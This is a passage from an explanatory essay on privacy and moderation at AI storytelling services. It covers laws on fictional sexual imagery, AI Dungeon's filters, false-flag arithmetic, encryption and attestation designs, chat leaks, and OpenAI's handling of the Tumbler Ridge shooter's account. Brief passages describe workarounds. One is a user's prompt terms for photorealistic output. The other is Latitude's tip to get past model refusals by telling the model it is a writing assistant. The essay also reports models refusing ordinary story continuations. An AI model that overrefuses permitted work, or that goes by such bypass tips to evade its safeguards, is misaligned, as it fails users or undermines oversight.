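British law goes further on drawings. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offence merely to possess certain pornographic and obscene images of children, expressly including imaginary children. A character counts as a child if that is the predominant impression, even if some physical features are adult, so saying that an anime character is 300 years old would be a poor defence. The offence does not cover written fiction, though publishing an obscene story can break the Obscene Publications Act 1959.

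Canada's Criminal Code also covers writing. Section 163.1 includes text whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of unlawful sexual activity with someone under 18. A work with a legitimate artistic purpose has a defence if it poses no undue risk of harm to minors. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada also made an exception for material that a person creates alone and keeps solely for their own use. This exception fits a diary well, but it is much less clear that it fits a story written with a company's model, since the user did not write every sentence and sent the text to a server.

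"Anything goes" is therefore bad legal advice in all three countries, especially for images. A British subscriber could commit an offence by keeping a drawing that no one else ever sees, even though NovelAI's encryption would make the offence harder to discover.

### Real people's likenesses

The private-fiction defence is weakest when the person depicted is real. At the 2022 launch, one Reddit user guessed that NovelAI had limited itself to anime and furry art to avoid legal trouble while leaving generation uncensored. The limit was not very firm. When another user asked about photorealistic humans, ainiwaffles recommended adding terms such as "realism" and "dramatic shadows" to the prompt. Users disagreed about the results. One said nobody would mistake them for photographs, and another compared them to a hyperrealistic oil painting.

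An anime drawing can still humiliate someone if the likeness is recognisable. A user could upload a classmate's photograph as the starting point for an image, and NovelAI says it does not store uploads, so it would have no record of whose face it was. The finished picture might also be hard to trace if the user saves it by right-clicking, which leaves out the prompt and settings that NovelAI's own save button includes.

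A written fantasy about a real person is closer to a daydream and probably harmless while it stays private. US federal law treats images of adults similarly. The Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes publishing an intimate fake without consent, but not making one. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also makes it an offence to create one. The US rule is stricter for images of children. An image altered to show an identifiable minor in a sexual act can count as child pornography without being obscene, because it harms a real child even if the scene never happened.

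## What a service can check without people reading stories

NovelAI leaves private text almost entirely to its users. Latitude chose a middle course for AI Dungeon after it stopped having people read private stories in August 2021. Software now checks what the model writes and blocks some of it, but the player faces no penalty. Latitude calls this the "walls approach", presumably because a wall in a game blocks players without punishing them.

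### How the walls approach works

AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* describes an automatic check on the model's replies. On each turn, the service decrypts the parts of the story that the model needs and generates several possible replies. An output filter checks them for content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. If a reply fails, the player gets one that passed and probably never notices. If they all fail, the player sees a message with ways to continue the story. For private single-player stories, Latitude says it has no flags, suspensions or bans, and that humans never review the blocked cases.

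This avoids the worst injustice of 2021, when players lost their accounts over sentences the model had written. But it also means that a player can still type a prohibited scene into a private story, and the filter can only stop the model from continuing it.

Generating several replies hides many false positives, but it also gives prohibited text more chances to get through. Suppose the service generates three replies per turn, and the filter wrongly rejects 1% of harmless replies and misses 5% of prohibited ones. If its mistakes were independent, it would reject three harmless replies only once in a million turns. But if all three replies were prohibited, the player would still receive one about 14% of the time. In practice, both effects are weaker because three continuations of the same scene have a lot in common, so the filter will tend to make the same mistake on all of them.

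The promise that humans never review blocked cases is too strong. According to AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?*, a player who thinks the filter has made a mistake can press a button and carry on, but this sends the story "anonymously" for review so that Latitude can improve the filter. Latitude doesn't say there that a person reviews the story, though it is hard to see how else it would learn that the filter was wrong. Removing the account name may not make a story anonymous, because players sometimes type real names into their stories. AI Dungeon's help page about unpublished content doesn't mention the button. It lists only two occasions on which staff read players' text: when a player gives permission during a support request, and when a player submits feedback that includes the current prompt.

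AI Dungeon's *What is Private, Unlisted, and Published Content?* says that even Latitude's staff "cannot see" private stories. That can't be literally true while Latitude holds the encryption keys. The page also says the filter stops "extremist content", but AI Dungeon's *Community Guidelines* name only the sexual exploitation of children. The guidelines are probably right, since they are more recent (Latitude revised them in November 2025) and agree with most of the other pages.

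Players can also run into limits that Latitude didn't set. Some models occasionally reply that they are sorry but can't continue. AI Dungeon calls this a hallucination caused by "censored training data", though it sounds more like a refusal the developer trained into the model. Latitude suggests trying again, or telling the model in its instructions that it is a writing assistant.

### Safety settings and outside scoring

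AI Dungeon also has a filter that players can adjust. The Safe setting blocks sexual, hateful, violent or triggering content, Moderate limits some of it, and Mature does not filter it. Latitude compares these settings to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. Players start on Safe and must confirm that they are at least 18 to choose Mature. The filter exists mainly to protect players from the model, so they can loosen it if it annoys them, but they cannot turn off the boundary on child exploitation.

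To apply the settings, AI Dungeon sends the model's replies to Hive, a company that scores content for safety. If a reply doesn't meet the player's threshold, the service supplies another or tells the player there was a problem. AI Dungeon says Hive deletes the text immediately after scoring it and doesn't look at it or train models on it. Players have only Latitude's word for this, and the Taskup leak showed that AI Dungeon text can leak once it reaches an outside company. The risk is probably smaller with Hive because it gets only the model's replies, not the whole request.

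Hive may not do all the scoring. *Moderation & Safety*, a lesson from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, says AI Dungeon's three settings correspond to custom policies for Llama Guard, a model Meta released to sort safe text from unsafe. Latitude could run Llama Guard on machines it controls, which would be better for privacy than sending replies to another company.

### Rules for published work

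Latitude is much stricter about what players publish. Software rates each scenario, a starting situation for others to play, as Everyone, Teen, Mature or Unrated. Players who disagree can ask for a person to review the rating. Explicit sex between consenting adults can be published as Unrated, whereas NovelAI keeps all sexual content out of Explore. AI Dungeon prohibits incest, sexual violence and any sexualisation of minors, real or fictional. A disclaimer that all characters are over 18 doesn't make sexual content acceptable in a high school setting. The guidelines permit sex with a vampire but not with a zombie, because a vampire has human intelligence and isn't rotting.

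Moderators can delete or re-rate published work, stop a player from publishing, or ban the player altogether for serious or frequent violations. None of this applies to private or unlisted stories, even though anyone with the link can read an unlisted one. A player could therefore share an unlisted story with hundreds of people without breaking the publishing rules.

### Why flags lead to human review

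Latitude can do without reviewers because a wrongly blocked reply does the player little harm. A wrongful ban or police report is far more serious, and even a filter that sounds accurate can be wrong about most of what it flags.

A hypothetical service's model writes 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 (0.1%) break the rules. The service's filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 950 outputs correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 9% of its flags are right. It misses the other 50 outputs that break the rules.

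If the service only blocks flagged replies, it wrongly replaces 9,990 of them. If it wants to ban or report users, someone has to review the flags first, and will read more than ten innocent passages for every guilty one. To make even half of the flags correct while catching as much, the service would have to cut its rate of wrongful flags from 1% to about 0.1%. That is especially hard with fiction, where murder and abuse are ordinary subjects.

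The service could wait until an account has collected several flags before anyone reviews it. This would help if the filter's mistakes were random, but a novelist writing about child abuse would set it off repeatedly. Some of the accounts with the most flags would therefore belong to people with the best reasons to want privacy.

DreamGen, another AI storytelling service, says in its *Terms of Service & Privacy Policy FAQ* that software enforces its rules on private stories and that people don't normally review the decisions. A user who appeals can consent to human review. This is fairer than having staff read every flagged passage, but a user who wants a mistake corrected may have to show a stranger the story.

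### Four designs compared

The table compares what a service can do under four designs. NovelAI comes closest to the first, AI Dungeon to the second and ChatGPT to the third.

| Design | Prevent | Detect | Report | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few filters, client-side encryption | Very little | Nothing in stored stories | Account records, and whatever other people bring to its attention | Account data, and readable requests that someone intercepts or logs |
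| Automatic blocking without records | Replies the filter recognises | One reply at a time, with no memory of earlier ones | Nothing about blocked replies | Stored stories, if the company holds the keys |
| Automatic flags with human review | Prohibited replies, and further use by banned accounts | Patterns across many conversations | Threats and suspected crimes | Conversations, flags and reviewers' copies |
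| Processing in protected hardware | Whatever the protected software blocks | Whatever that software checks | Only what that software sends out | Very little, unless the hardware or the user's device fails |

A service can combine parts of these designs. Anlatan could add a filter like AI Dungeon's and still encrypt stored stories, because its servers already handle readable text when the model runs. NovelAI's lack of filters is therefore a choice about content rather than a result of its encryption. Latitude could also keep its walls and let players hold their own encryption keys.

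Blocking without keeping records leaves a safety gap, because a filter that saves nothing about each reply can't detect that someone has spent three weeks asking about the same school. Detecting that requires a record linking the requests, which somebody could also steal, demand in court or misuse.

### Processing that the operator cannot inspect

Confer, a chatbot that Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike launched in December 2025, uses the fourth design. It stores conversations with client-side encryption, as NovelAI does with stories. It also runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the machine's owner can't read it. The user's device encrypts each message so that only the software in that environment can decrypt it. This is meant to keep Confer from reading messages while the model processes them, whereas NovelAI's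 servers receive readable text.

Users can check the claim through remote attestation. When the protected system starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The user's app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of the releases Confer lists in a public log. Researchers can read the published source code, build the software themselves and see whether they get the same fingerprint. If Confer secretly added a program to copy messages, the fingerprint would change and the app should refuse to connect.

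Few users will check the software themselves, but they benefit if a few experts do. Such a check is much better evidence than a promise not to keep logs. Researchers could also check a filter this way, to confirm that it blocks certain replies and sends no report to anyone.

The user still has to trust the chipmaker and the app that performs the check. The protection is also vulnerable to someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with such a key could fake the attestation. The attack is far harder than reading an ordinary server's log, but the company that hosts the machines has the physical access it requires.

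### Leaked and sold conversations

Recent leaks suggest that stored archives are often a greater privacy risk than curious employees. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes a badly configured database at Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An independent researcher could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, including complete chat histories. Some users had asked for help writing suicide notes. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) reports 406 million records and 18 million users for the same app, but its summary is AI-generated, so 404 Media's account is probably more reliable. Encryption with keys held by the users would have protected most of this data, as it would have in AI Dungeon's 2021 breach.

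Client-side encryption of stored text would have protected users less at Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two companion apps that exposed intimate conversations from over 400,000 people. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) reports that Cybernews researchers found an unprotected Kafka broker, which passes messages between parts of a service. The fourth design would protect such messages in transit because nothing outside the protected hardware could decrypt them.

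A company can also sell its archive legally. Character.AI, where people role-play with invented characters, went into bankruptcy in October 2026. *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Adults' chat histories will go to the buyer if the court approves. Forty-two attorneys general objected to an earlier version of the deal that covered accounts of users under 18, and Character.AI says the current version excludes them.

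That version also included the company's internal risk scores for users. The scores probably came from automatic checks on conversations, in which case the results of moderation were for sale too. The US Department of Justice said in a filing that the chatbots had assured users their conversations would stay confidential. Client-side encryption would be much harder for a new owner to get around than a chatbot's assurance, which can't bind them. Someone who bought NovelAI would get encrypted stories, but they would also control the website's code.

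### The account that OpenAI did not report

The strongest case for human review involves violence. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

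OpenAI's vice president of global policy told the Canadian government in a letter that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a police referral (O'Leary, 2026). The attacker had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. British Columbia sued in September 2026, alleging that the review team recommended telling the police and that OpenAI's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested this allegation, and OpenAI has not released the conversations.

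OpenAI's software found the account and people read the posts. If the province is right, the failure was in the decision that followed. Nobody can know whether calling the police would have prevented the attack, but without the flag OpenAI would have had nothing to tell them. A service built like NovelAI would have kept no record for anyone to review. AI Dungeon's private boundary doesn't cover violence, so the posts would not have triggered it.

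Storytelling services shouldn't necessarily copy OpenAI. Describing a shooting to a general chatbot is a little unusual, but on AI Dungeon it may be routine. A much larger share of the same filter's flags would be wrong there, and reviewers would have less to help them tell a real plan from fiction.

### Teen safety, freedom and privacy at OpenAI

OpenAI had admitted to the conflict between privacy and detecting misuse five months before the attack. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) argued that conversations with AI deserve protection similar to that for talks with a doctor or lawyer. He said OpenAI was developing security features to keep data private even from its employees. But software would still look for serious misuse, and the company might send the worst cases, such as threats to someone's life, to human reviewers. He acknowledged that not everyone would agree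 with this compromise.

Altman wrote in the statement that an adult should get help writing a story that depicts a suicide, but a teenager should not. If a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and then the authorities if harm seemed imminent.

OpenAI has since put much of the teenage part into practice. It introduced parental controls and age prediction, and in August 2026 it launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places users in this version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if software estimates that they are under 18. Pandey reports in *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT For Teens' With Stronger Safeguards Amid Legal Pressure* that the teen version alerts parents to high-risk conversations. Child safety experts interviewed for Bonifacic's *Child safety experts are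 skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) said the company still had to prove it could be trusted.

OpenAI has also become more willing to contact the police. Its reviewers no longer expect a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before reporting an account, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the Tumbler Ridge account under the new criteria. The looser criteria should help identify more dangerous people, but they will also lead to police visits to more people who pose no danger.

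Age prediction has drawbacks for adults as well. AI Dungeon only asks players to confirm their age before they choose the Mature setting, which a 15-year-old can easily get around. OpenAI's method is harder to fool, but it estimates age from how people use ChatGPT, so software has to analyse adults' behaviour to find the teenagers. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT treats the user as a minor. An adult novelist mistaken for a minor could lose help with a chapter about suicide, and might have to show identification to get it back.
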